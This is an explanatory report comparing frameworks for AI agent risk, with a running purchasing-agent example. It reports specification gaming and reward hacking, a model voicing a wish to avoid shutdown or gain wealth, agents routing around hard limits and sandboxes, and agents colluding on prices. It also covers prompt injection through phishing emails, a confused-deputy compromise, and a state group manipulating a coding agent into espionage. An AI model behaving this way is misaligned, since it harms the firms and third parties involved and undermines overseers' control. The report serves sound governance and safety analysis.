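# Comparing academic, developer and government frameworks for the risks of AI agents

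## What an AI agent is, and which documents to compare

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set, with limited supervision. Where a chatbot would only answer a question, an agent might also search the web, open a file, email a colleague and read the reply. Agents already write code, answer customers and handle office paperwork, and because they act, their errors can include wrong payments, deleted files and leaked records. University researchers, AI companies and governments have each published frameworks for these risks, which are documents that organize what can go wrong and usually suggest remedies. The frameworks differ in age, purpose and intended reader, and someone who compares them without checking for this can mistake those differences for disagreement about AI.

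### One agent and its parts

A manufacturing firm might rent a purchasing agent from a software company. The agent reads emails from suppliers, compares their prices and delivery dates with what the warehouse needs, picks a supplier and places the order. The employee who used to do this work now supervises the agent.

An agent has four main parts, all described in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The model is a large language model, software that reads text and works out what to do next. The instructions are plain-language commands that set the agent's role and limits, such as buying only from approved suppliers. Tools connect the model to other systems, which here are the inbox, the stock database and the ordering system. Memory holds what the agent may need again, such as past orders and earlier correspondence.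 IMDA also includes the agent's ability to plan, the protocols it uses to communicate with tools and other agents, and the controls and logs that keep it in check.

Two properties determine how much damage such a system can do. The first is its action-space, the set of things its tools and permissions let it do. A purchasing agent that can read the inbox can only suggest purchases unless it also has an ordering tool, which lets it spend the firm's money. Some agents work through an ordinary computer and browser, so they can do nearly anything a person could do at that screen. The second property is autonomy, which is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach the goal, without a person approving each step. IMDA says autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on the level of human involvement, which ranges from approving every action to only observing. With the same tools, the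 purchasing agent would have more autonomy if the firm told it to use its judgement than if it had to follow a fixed procedure, such as collecting three quotes and taking the cheapest.

It helps to distinguish an agent's autonomy from its access to tools, because limits on one do not replace limits on the other. A strict procedure in the instructions lowers autonomy, but anyone who gets the agent to ignore its instructions can still use the ordering tool. IMDA therefore prefers access controls that stop an agent from calling a tool over prompts that ask it not to.

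Three more terms recur across the frameworks. Human approval is a rule that a person must agree before the agent takes a given action, such as placing an order above a certain value. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It weakens human approval over time, because an employee who has seen months of sensible orders will probably skim the next one. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, so the purchasing agent would have access to the supplier inbox but not to payroll.

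Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an agent reads, so that it acts for an attacker. The purchasing agent is exposed to this because it reads emails from strangers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber agencies in five countries, gives the example of phishing emails that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a goal in a way that the person who set it did not intend. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates to avoid reboots. Similarly, a purchasing agent told to cut the price per unit might order ten years' worth of boxes.

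The same guidance contains a hypothetical scenario very similar to that of the purchasing agent. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. These actions trigger no alerts, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried them out. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy". Least privilege would have reduced the loss even if the break-in had still succeeded.

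### The four parties

Deciding who should have prevented that loss requires names for the parties involved. The most widely useful set comes from OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The model developer is the company that trains the AI model inside the agent. The system deployer builds or runs the agent on top of that model and offers it to users. The user is the person or firm that gives the agent its task. Third parties are everyone else whom the agent affects. In the purchasing case, an AI company is the model developer, the software company is the system deployer and the manufacturing firm is the user. Suppliers are third parties, including those whose offers the agent unfairly passes over. IMDA lists biased vendor selection among the harms that agents can cause.

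One company can hold several of these roles. In the white paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI is the model developer and shares the deployer's role with the business that built the app. Even when the roles are distinct, it can be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys a non-refundable plane ticket to Japan. Each party can blame the others, because the developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have made the purchases themselves, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

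"Deployer" means different things in different frameworks. Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI use it for the party that builds and operates the system. Singapore's IMDA calls that party the system provider, or app developer, and reserves "deployer" for the organisation that puts the agent to work. The manufacturing firm is therefore a user in OpenAI's terms and a deployer in IMDA's. Anyone who overlooks this difference will wrongly report that both frameworks place a given duty on the same party, when one means the software company and the other means its customer. The OpenAI sense is the better one to standardise on because it separates the party that can change the system from the party that only sets it a task.

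### What each kind of document is for

An academic paper makes an argument that other researchers can check and dispute, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. A company white paper adds a firm's view to a debate before the rules have settled. Shavit and colleagues present their practices as building blocks, list open questions about them, and say they don't yet have strong recommendations on how to structure accountability. It would be odd to criticize their paper for lacking enforcement, but it is fair to note that their employer sells the systems under discussion.

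Voluntary guidance recommends what organisations should do but does not require it. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information launched IMDA's framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance for organisations that want to deploy agents, and as a living document open to feedback. *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, says that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A firm in Singapore would therefore be accountable for a bad order placed by its purchasing agent, even if nobody there had read the framework.

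A binding law, such as the European Union's AI Act, creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) remark in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* that the Act sets out principles without examining specific technical measures for managing risks. That is a reasonable description but a weak criticism, because legislators commonly leave technical detail to standards and guidance. The same passage groups the Act with the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute, as regulatory frameworks. NIST's framework is voluntary, so the grouping obscures the distinction readers most need, between binding and voluntary frameworks.

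### The main documents

This report compares five documents from three groups. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Chan and colleagues, comes from academia. OpenAI's white paper and Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) come from companies. IMDA's framework and the joint cyber guidance come from governments.

Each partner agency publicised the joint guidance separately, so it can look like several documents. NSA (2026), a press release from the American signals intelligence agency, is dated 30 April, and CISA (2026), a notice from the American civilian cyber agency, went out on 1 May. Both refer to a single text by six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), so a comparison should include it only once.

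| Document | Author | Date | Version | Audience | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* | Chan and colleagues | 2023 | Conference paper | Researchers | None |
| *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* | Shavit and colleagues, OpenAI | 2023 | Unnumbered, no date on first page | Companies, policymakers, courts, researchers | None; proposes practices |
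| *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* | Google DeepMind | 2024 | Unnumbered | Researchers and policymakers | None |
| *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* | IMDA, Singapore | Launched 22 January 2026; current text 20 May, updated 5 June | 1.5 | Organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them | Voluntary; existing law applies regardless |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies | 30 April or 1 May 2026 | Unnumbered | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Advisory |

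None of the five documents is binding, so a comparison that needs a binding text has to add one and label it as a different kind of document. The government documents in the table also lean towards security and deployment. *Agentic AI*, on the law blog Inside Global Tech, tracks the growing commentary on agents from data protection regulators, including France's CNIL, Britain's ICO and Spain's AEPD. A comparison concerned with privacy should include this commentary, because readers of a table without it could conclude that governments care less about personal data than they do.

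### Where selection goes wrong

The most common error is to treat documents from different years as if they were written at the same time. Shavit and colleagues wrote when GPT-4 was OpenAI's current model, and judged that such systems could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They also said that none of their practices covered protecting agents from hijacking by attackers, and that they expected this problem to need new ones. In 2026 the cyber agencies built their whole guidance around security. Much of this difference may be due to the years between the documents, rather than to OpenAI taking security less seriously than governments do, but only OpenAI's later documents can show how much.

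Khoo and colleagues cite OpenAI's white paper as a 2025 work, an understandable mistake because its first page has no date. The paper is from 2023, so anyone who copies the reference will make the gap between it and the 2026 guidance look two years shorter than it is.

Using an outdated version does similar harm. Singapore's IMDA published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The new version added a section on systemic and multi-agent risks, which covers, among other things, harm that arises when agents interact and that testing each agent alone would not reveal. It added system complexity and reliance on third-party products to the factors in a risk assessment. It also suggested that organisations monitor how often and how fast human reviewers overrule an agent, as a check on automation bias. Someone using the January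 text could conclude that the framework overlooks multi-agent risk, which has not been true since May.

News coverage makes this mistake easier. An October report, The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*, accurately describes a new testing kit as building on the framework launched in January, but a reader who looks for the January document will find the old version. Version 1.5 may also soon be out of date. In CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026), a senior minister of state says the government is reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents. It is safest to record the version number and the date of checking, and to check again before publishing.

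Some documents fit no single group. Academics wrote the International AI Safety Report for governments, which had asked for it. The paper by Khoo, Foo and Lee is structured like academic work, with an abstract and a literature review, and was posted as a preprint. But two of its three authors work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and the third works for a university. Classifying the paper as academic because of where it appeared would put a government agency's views in the wrong group.

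It would also count those views twice. IMDA adapted its diagram of an agent's parts from GovTech's framework, the one this paper introduces, and took its working definition of an agent from the International AI Safety Report. The same document also draws on Anthropic, the World Economic Forum and several company case studies. Agreement between IMDA and GovTech on the parts of an agent is therefore not evidence that two independent groups reached the same view.

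A workable rule for mixed documents is to record separately who employs the authors, who commissioned the work and whom it addresses. The employer matters most for judging whether incentives shaped the text, and the addressee for explaining why it covers some topics in more detail than others. A finding that reverses when a single mixed document is moved to another category depends on how that document was classified and should be dropped.

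A government can publish different guidance for different readers. On 6 November 2026, three Singapore agencies, including IMDA, issued advice for consumers who use personal AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*, the advice says that users remain responsible for what their agents do on their behalf and may in some circumstances be liable. IMDA's framework is for organisations and concentrates on what they must put in place. Treating the consumer advice as Singapore's position would suggest that the burden falls on the individual, but that emphasis reflects the advice's intended readers more than Singapore's policy.

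### Five questions for every document

On 4 November 2026 Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state in Singapore, told Parliament that confidence in agents depends on knowing who the agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports the speech, which responded to a proposal for a national registry of agents. Her questions suit someone dealing with one particular agent, such as a supplier deciding whether to honour an order from the purchasing agent. Comparing documents requires a broader set of questions, because authors may disagree about which systems are in scope and which harms matter before they reach accountability.

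1. What counts as an agent? Shavit and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree, which rises with the difficulty of the goal, the complexity of the surroundings, the ability to adapt and the capacity to work unsupervised. IMDA concentrates on agents built on generative AI models. The purchasing agent qualifies either way. An old stock program that reorders boxes whenever the count drops below a fixed number scores low on the first test and lies outside IMDA's focus.

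2. What can go wrong? Causes and outcomes need separate columns. The purchasing agent might order far too many boxes because it invented a stock figure, because a supplier's email hijacked it or because the firm worded its goal badly, and each cause calls for a different remedy.

3. Who is harmed? Losses to the firm that uses the agent are the easiest to notice. Third parties, such as the supplier who lost a contract to a biased choice, never agreed to deal with an agent and may not know that they did.

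4. Who must act? The answer should name one or more of the four parties, after translating terms such as "deployer". Some authors never assign a duty to anyone in particular, and an empty cell is the honest entry for them.

5. With what force? The verbs are a first clue: "could", "should" and "must" are different commitments. The firmer test is to ask who can impose a penalty on the purchasing firm, or on the company that rents it the agent, if either one ignores the document.

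## What academic researchers say can go wrong

Academic papers are not binding. Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent, what goes wrong, who suffers and who must act, often because they aim to protect different people.

### Slow harms and the people who bear them

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, draw no line between agents and other software. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

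- Underspecification is how far a system can reach a goal when nobody has told it how.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions change the world without a person stepping in.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if its makers had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another or look a long way ahead.

The purchasing agent scores high on all four if the firm tells it only to keep the warehouse stocked at the lowest cost, lets it place orders itself and expects it to plan a year ahead. The old stock program acts as directly, but a programmer specified exactly what it should do. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them, so in their terms the robots have autonomy without agency.

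These researchers worry most about systemic and delayed harms, which spread through a society and appear long after their cause. One example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped push up rents across the United States. The harm comes from the combined increases, so no single rent would count as an incident. Another example is a social media recommendation system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a score. If the score is long-run engagement, the system has an incentive to change what users want, because users with different tastes may be easier to keep.

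Chan and colleagues also expect people to lose collective control. Separate institutions may each have sensible reasons to hand a decision over to AI systems, until nobody can explain or reverse the overall direction. Power may also concentrate among what the sociologists Burrell and Fourcade call the coding elite, a circle of developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors. Finally, some harms will be unexpected. In the video game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximise its score left the course and kept circling, which earned points without finishing the race. This behaviour, called specification gaming, would matter far more in finance or health care.

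On this account, designers overlook marginalised groups, among others. The tenant in the rent example did not choose the algorithm and probably doesn't know about it. The landlord and the software company, who could change it, don't pay the higher rent. Chan and colleagues warn that designers who know a system might game its objective could still deploy it if the harm falls on others.

Some critics object that talk of AI agency is a myth that hides the people behind the machine. Chan and colleagues share this worry, but they argue that people who assume software can't have agency won't notice when they are giving up their own to it. Agency and responsibility are also separate, since an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes the harm. This is a good answer to a company that blames its agent. It is less useful for deciding which company is responsible, because Chan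 and colleagues hold corporations, regulators and developers accountable together without dividing the duty among them. In the case of the cheesecake and the plane ticket, their argument would establish that some person must answer for the ticket, but not which one.

Chan and colleagues propose remedies mainly for designers and governments. They suggest simulating a system's effects before release, limiting the computing power available for training, and creating a regulator that would vet algorithms as the US Food and Drug Administration vets drugs. They also raise the possibility of legally barring systems above a certain threshold of agency from sectors such as energy, finance and criminal justice. This would require a way to measure agency, which they leave to later work.

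### When agents meet other agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers only risks that arise when AI agents interact, and leaves out any that a single system could pose in essentially the same way. For example, a firm can test its purchasing agent thoroughly and still not know what will happen when a supplier's sales agent answers its emails. The paper sorts failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want them to cooperate.

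Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. The researchers demonstrated this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, acting as drivers who had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They trained one on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to pull left. This pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows how badly such a clash can go, but not how often agents in use would clash, because the researchers chose the conflicting rules.

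Conflict, in the broad sense used here, means that agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. The report cites Piatti and colleagues (2024), who tested 15 language models on sharing a fishing lake, a common pasture and a limit on industrial pollution. Even the best models sustained the resource only 54% of the time, though models have improved considerably since. In a more everyday example, an assistant books a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. Purchasing agents could reserve suppliers' stock in the same way.

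Collusion is cooperation where the public needs competition. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and the report cites research that found a 28% rise in margins in markets with two sellers. Such software can collude without being programmed to, because it can learn that high prices are profitable. This is the strongest evidence for any of the three failures, since it comes from prices that customers actually paid.

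Seven risk factors can contribute to these failures. Agents may hold information that others lack, which makes bargaining harder and deception easier. Small changes in how agents connect can alter the behaviour of a whole network, and agents that adapt to one another can fall into feedback loops. Competition between agents may favour undesirable traits. An agent may be unable to make credible promises, or may make a threat that it can't withdraw. A group of agents may acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has. Networks of agents also create new opportunities for attackers.

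The main lesson for comparing frameworks is that a remedy aimed at one agent and its user can work fully and still not prevent all harm. For example, two agents that faithfully serve their own firms may raise prices for everyone else. Hammond and colleagues therefore call for tests of agents in groups, secure protocols for interactions between agents, and work on who is liable when no single system caused the harm.

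These findings aren't independent of the other main documents. Alan Chan, lead author of the 2023 paper, is this report's second author, and Iason Gabriel, lead author of Google DeepMind's paper on assistants, also contributed. Other contributors worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Coding the report only as academic would leave out those employers.

### How much an agent should decide

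Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. They describe five levels of autonomy, based on the role left to the user. To show that this choice is separate from capability, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

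| Level | User's role | The research agent of Feng and colleagues | The purchasing agent at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and leads the work | Compares quotes on request; the employee places each order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan the user can edit, then shares the work; the user can take over at any time | Gathers quotes while the employee negotiates |
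| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice; the user can request changes but may be unable to take over | Runs the purchase and asks whether price or delivery date matters more |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone except when it needs a password or a decision on a consequential step | Picks the supplier and asks the employee to approve the order |
| 5 | Observer | Writes the whole report; the user can only read the logs or switch it off | Orders by itself; the employee can read the log or shut it down |

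Feng and colleagues use "agency" for an agent's capacity to act on an intention, which depends heavily on its tools. This meaning is close to action-space and narrower than Chan and colleagues' use of the word. In Feng and colleagues' terms, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy.

Level numbers aren't comparable between scales either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, compares Feng and colleagues' scale with one on which the AI is the consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. On theirs, the user is the consultant at level 3. A table that lists only "level 3" or "consultant" will mix up two different arrangements.

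The proposed remedy is an autonomy certificate. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, with evidence that it operates at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The certificate would cover the agent only with its current model, prompts, tools and operating environment, so the software company would have to renew it before connecting the purchasing agent to, say, the payroll system.

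An evaluator would find the level by first running the agent without help, then adding user involvement until it passed a set standard. But this measures how much help an agent needs, which depends partly on its capability. An unreliable agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round and could get a lower level than a reliable one, although both work unsupervised. A certifier would also need to observe whether the agent stops to consult anyone.

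Commercial pressure may leave developers less freedom to choose than the argument implies. Chan and colleagues expect firms with more agentic systems to earn more because they automate more, and Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act alone to outcompete those that wait for people. A software company might prefer level 3 for its purchasing agent and still sell level 4 because its rivals do.

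### Whether to stop short of full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users cede control. They oppose developing fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control, though the balance of benefits and risks in those systems depends on the task and the kind of human involvement.

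Feng and colleagues did not write a rebuttal, but their paper gives strong grounds for questioning whether ceding control to an agent always increases risk. Their example of a calculator agent shows that ceding control can be harmless when the agent can take very few actions. They also suggest that when information is too complex for the user to follow, the user's intervention may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Human control can also be nominal, since a level 4 agent that needs only a quick approval before doing something dangerous carries risks similar to those of a level 5 agent.

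User control also protects other people only if the user means well. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, recount Anthropic's disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's coding agent into spying on roughly 30 targets, with the agent carrying out 80 to 90% of the attack. The agent's autonomy saved the attackers a great deal of work, but requiring more human approval would not have protected the targets if the attackers were the ones approving.

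This reply refutes the general claim that risk rises with autonomy, but it is a much weaker objection to Mitchell and colleagues' specific proposal. They would not forbid the calculator agent, because it can't write code beyond its constraints. An agent that can do so can expand its own action-space, and least privilege then stops working as a safeguard. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Their clearest exception is a closed environment whose effects can't reach the outside world, and that exception holds only if the environment really is closed. The reply therefore doesn't refute the narrower rule against agents that can extend their own permissions outside containment.

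*Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but that depends on which of the two definitions of full autonomy applies. If it means that the user can intervene only with an off-switch, even a modest background program built on a language model could qualify.

### What the law of agency adds

The much older legal meaning of "agent" is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to describe what can go wrong with AI agents. In its example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months with a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should ask for consent or whether it may hire other agents.

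Kolt sorts such problems into four kinds. The agent may know things its user doesn't. It may exceed its authority or read its instructions in a way nobody intended. It may not act in its user's best interests. It may also delegate to other agents, so that the user no longer knows who is doing the work. A firm has the same problems with a person who buys things for it, but it can offer that person a bonus, check the work or sue. Kolt doubts these methods will work on AI agents, since money may not change how software pursues a goal, people may be unable to follow decisions made so quickly, and it is unclear how anyone would penalise a program. He proposes three principles instead: agents should serve interests wider than the user's, outsiders should be able to see how agents are built and run, and the law should allocate liability among those who design, operate and use them.

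Kolt borrows the vocabulary of agency law without claiming that the law applies to software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the common law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, at least "at present". The legal scholar Simon Chesterman points out that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. If a court instead treated the purchasing agent as a legal agent, the firm might argue that an absurd order was outside the agent's authority, leaving the supplier with a claim against a piece of software. This risk supports the view of Chan and colleagues that a person should remain answerable.

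Legal scholars also disagree about how loyal an agent should be to its principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that it should be loyal unless an action would break the law. On that view, a developer that imposes its own idea of harmlessness, or a deployer that adds secret instructions, can wrong the user. If the cheapest supplier treated its workers badly but legally, a strictly loyal purchasing agent would still buy from it if that served the firm best, whereas an agent under Kolt's wider duty would also consider the workers' interests. Strict loyalty is easier for a court to apply, but it gives third parties no protection beyond existing law. The wider duty protects them better, but only if someone can decide whose interests count and by how much.

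### Different victims, different remedies

| Account | What counts as an agent | What goes wrong | Who suffers | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Any algorithmic system, by degree | Slow harms, lost collective control, gamed objectives | Marginalised and overlooked groups | Designers and governments |
| Hammond and colleagues | Autonomous, goal-directed systems in groups | Miscoordination, conflict, collusion | Consumers, rival users, the wider public | Researchers, developers, regulators |
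| Feng and colleagues | Software with one or more AI models that acts in an environment | Unchecked errors, careless approval | Mainly the user | Developers and outside certifiers |
| Kolt | Systems that carry out complex tasks with little human involvement | Hidden information, excess of authority, disloyalty | The user, then third parties | Lawmakers and everyone in the supply chain |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Autonomous, goal-directed systems | Growing risk as users cede control | People generally | Developers, by stopping short |

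Fairness researchers usually begin with the people automated decisions already harm most, which leads them to recommend audits, public oversight and bans in sensitive sectors. Lawyers begin with the person who delegated the task, so they focus on duties and liability. Researchers on catastrophic risk begin with whole societies, or with humanity, and want to know whether anyone could still stop a system. Because compensation is no use after a catastrophe, they put limits on capability and autonomy first.

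Few papers belong wholly to one group. Chan and colleagues presented their paper at a fairness conference, but it includes a standard worry from catastrophic-risk research, that systems with different goals might all seek money or power as a means. Hammond and colleagues discuss escalation between AI-controlled states in war games, but they deliberately offer more modest examples than the literature on human extinction. Coding each harm in a paper separately is therefore better than assigning its authors to one group.

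Work published in 2026 has moved from arguments about risk towards practical tools. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at IBM often contained risks by making their agents less agentic. It also lists classifications of attackers, studies of bias across multi-stage workflows, and frameworks for young people and for psychotherapy agents. The list includes the Berkeley profile (Madkour and colleagues, 2026), which adapts general standards to agentic AI for practitioners and policymakers. The profile suits an organisation that already follows such standards better than one that wants to know which harms matter most.

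The ARC framework of Liu and colleagues turns the academic levels into a score. All three work for the Responsible AI Institute, and one also has a post at Imperial College London, so this too is a mixed document. An organisation rates its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, reversibility and the number of people a failure would affect. A 3 on any dimension, or level 5 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, puts the agent in the high-risk tier.

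The purchasing agent scores 3 for authority to act if it can complete transactions, so it is high-risk even when an employee approves every order. This caution is defensible because approval easily becomes a habit, but it means that adding human approval would never lower the firm's tier. Liu and colleagues also average the scores to separate low risk from medium, but the average has no effect. An agent with any 2 is already medium, and an agent with no score above 1 averages exactly 1, so the highest score decides the tier.

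### Agency, capability or scale

Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues as showing that harms become more likely and more severe as agency increases. Chan and colleagues argued that we should expect this, but they did not measure it. They proposed measures of agency partly so that others could study when it causes harm.

Harms from AI agents may have causes other than agency, such as capability (how well a system performs its tasks) or scale (how many people or decisions it reaches). One way to separate these from agency is to imagine the same system with less agency, for instance with a person approving each action, and see whether the harm remains.

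In the rent example, tenants would probably pay much the same if thousands of landlords each approved the rent that one program suggested. The harm comes from scale, because many landlords rely on a single source. Chan and colleagues concede something similar about social media, where many of the harms they list don't involve algorithms trained to act over long periods. They are cautious there because the platforms are so large, and they note that Facebook has almost three billion users. Concentration of power also has little to do with agency. It follows largely from the cost of training large models, and a few companies could dominate a market in very capable chatbots that never took an action.

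Specification gaming depends on agency. The boat in CoastRunners went in circles because it was pursuing a score, and it didn't need to be very capable or affect many people. Greater capability makes the problem worse. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that larger models and longer training can abruptly increase gaming. A recommendation system also needs a goal and a long horizon to reshape its users' tastes, and its scale determines how many people it affects.

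Power-seeking is the least certain case. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model given more reinforcement learning more often expressed a wish to gain wealth or avoid being shut off. They infer that the training made the model more agentic, but warn that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it and that extra training may change more than a model's agency.

Loss of collective control has two causes, capability and agency. A government won't hand tax policy to a system that it thinks is incompetent, so the system must first be capable or appear to be. The harm arises only when the system then makes decisions with little human direction, which is agency. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents become better at communicating, but they think that conflict and collusion could get worse. There is already evidence that some of the fairly simple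 pricing algorithms now in use learn to collude.

Researchers will struggle to separate these causes by observation alone, because developers tend to increase them together. Chan and colleagues argue that training larger models on more data makes systems more agentic. A fair test would repeat Feng and colleagues' thought experiment with real systems. It would keep the model, tools and task fixed, change only the user's role, and count harms to third parties as well as errors.

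The distinction matters most for remedies. A rule that applies only above a certain level of agency would cover a trading system that pursues profit for months without supervision. It might not cover a program that only suggests rents, although rising rents are one of the harms Chan and colleagues cite in their argument. A limit on how many landlords may rely on the same program would help tenants more.

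## OpenAI's seven practices and later company documents

OpenAI's white paper of December 2023 tries to divide responsibility for an agent among the parties involved, which Chan and colleagues had not done. Shavit and colleagues propose seven practices in the paper, discuss who could carry out each one and list open questions. Companies have since answered some of those questions by building products and testing attacks on their own systems. They have made much less progress on who should be held responsible for the harm an agent causes.

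### Agenticness and three kinds of problem

Shavit and colleagues call the degree to which a system is an agent its "agenticness", and they illustrate each of its four components with a comparison:

- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can reach. An assistant that answers questions about programming and law has more of it than software that only sorts the questions by subject.
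- Environmental complexity is how demanding the surroundings are in which the system can succeed. A program that plays every board game expertly has more of it than a chess program.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Rule-based customer-service software has less of it than human staff.
- Independent execution is how reliably the system reaches its goals with little supervision. A car that drives itself in certain conditions has more of it than a car that always needs a driver.

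More competent agents mostly score higher on these components. Chan and colleagues also consider how directly a system changes the world, which nothing on OpenAI's list closely matches. A purchasing agent that places bad orders without asking anyone would score lower on independent execution than one that places good orders, even though the bad orders would cost the firm more. Agenticness is therefore a poor measure of danger, and a comparison should record an agent's action-space separately.

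In a footnote, the white paper also distinguishes three kinds of problem. A failure occurs when the agent doesn't reach its objective or reaches it in a harmful way, such as by ordering ten times too many boxes. A vulnerability lets an attacker take over or undermine the agent, as a supplier might with a doctored email. An abuse occurs when someone uses the agent for a harmful purpose, such as an employee who has it steer contracts to a friend. These problems need different remedies. For example, having the employee approve every order might catch the surplus boxes, but it won't help if that employee is misusing the agent.

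### Someone has to answer for the harm

Every party in the cheesecake and plane ticket story could have prevented the harm. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk about the paper, Shavit (2024) warned that when everybody could have acted, perhaps nobody feels it was their responsibility.

Shavit and colleagues respond that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. An AI system can't fill this role alone. They reason that a party has an incentive to prevent a harm if it expects to bear the cost. They cite Air Canada, whose chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible, and it lost the case.

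Society would first agree on baseline practices for developers, deployers and users. After an accident, the accountable party would be whoever had departed from the baseline in a way that let the harm happen. If the baseline required the software company to build in approval for large orders and the company hadn't done so, it would be accountable for the surplus boxes.

If everyone followed the baseline and the agent still ordered ten years' worth of boxes, nobody would be at fault under this test, but the principle would still require somebody to be accountable. Assigning responsibility in that case would take another rule, such as liability without fault or compulsory insurance, and the white paper doesn't recommend one. It also doesn't set one division of responsibility for every setting. The doctor, as the user, may bear more responsibility for a diagnostic agent in a hospital, while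 a company may bear more if it sells the same agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool.

### The seven practices

Shavit and colleagues intend the practices to work together, so that one safeguard catches what another misses. They also say that all seven together can't fully control the risks of 2023's systems, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones.

To evaluate an agent's suitability, the system deployer or the user should check that it can do the job reliably in the conditions it will meet. This is hard because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. One early deployer, building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud services, tested information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately, but passing those tests doesn't show that an agent can chain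 the steps together. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" suggests few better methods than testing the whole agent in conditions close to real use, and it leaves open how much testing is enough.

Shavit said in his talk that limiting an agent's actions and requiring human approval is mainly the deployer's job, although developers and users can set limits too. The user then has to judge each request, and someone who must approve many actions quickly will start to approve them without proper review. An agent may also find a way around hard limits. For example, a purchasing agent without an ordering tool could still email a supplier and ask for a delivery. The paper suggests letting agents reach the outside world only through monitored channels. It already expressed doubt that existing sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run untrusted software, could contain very capable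 agents.

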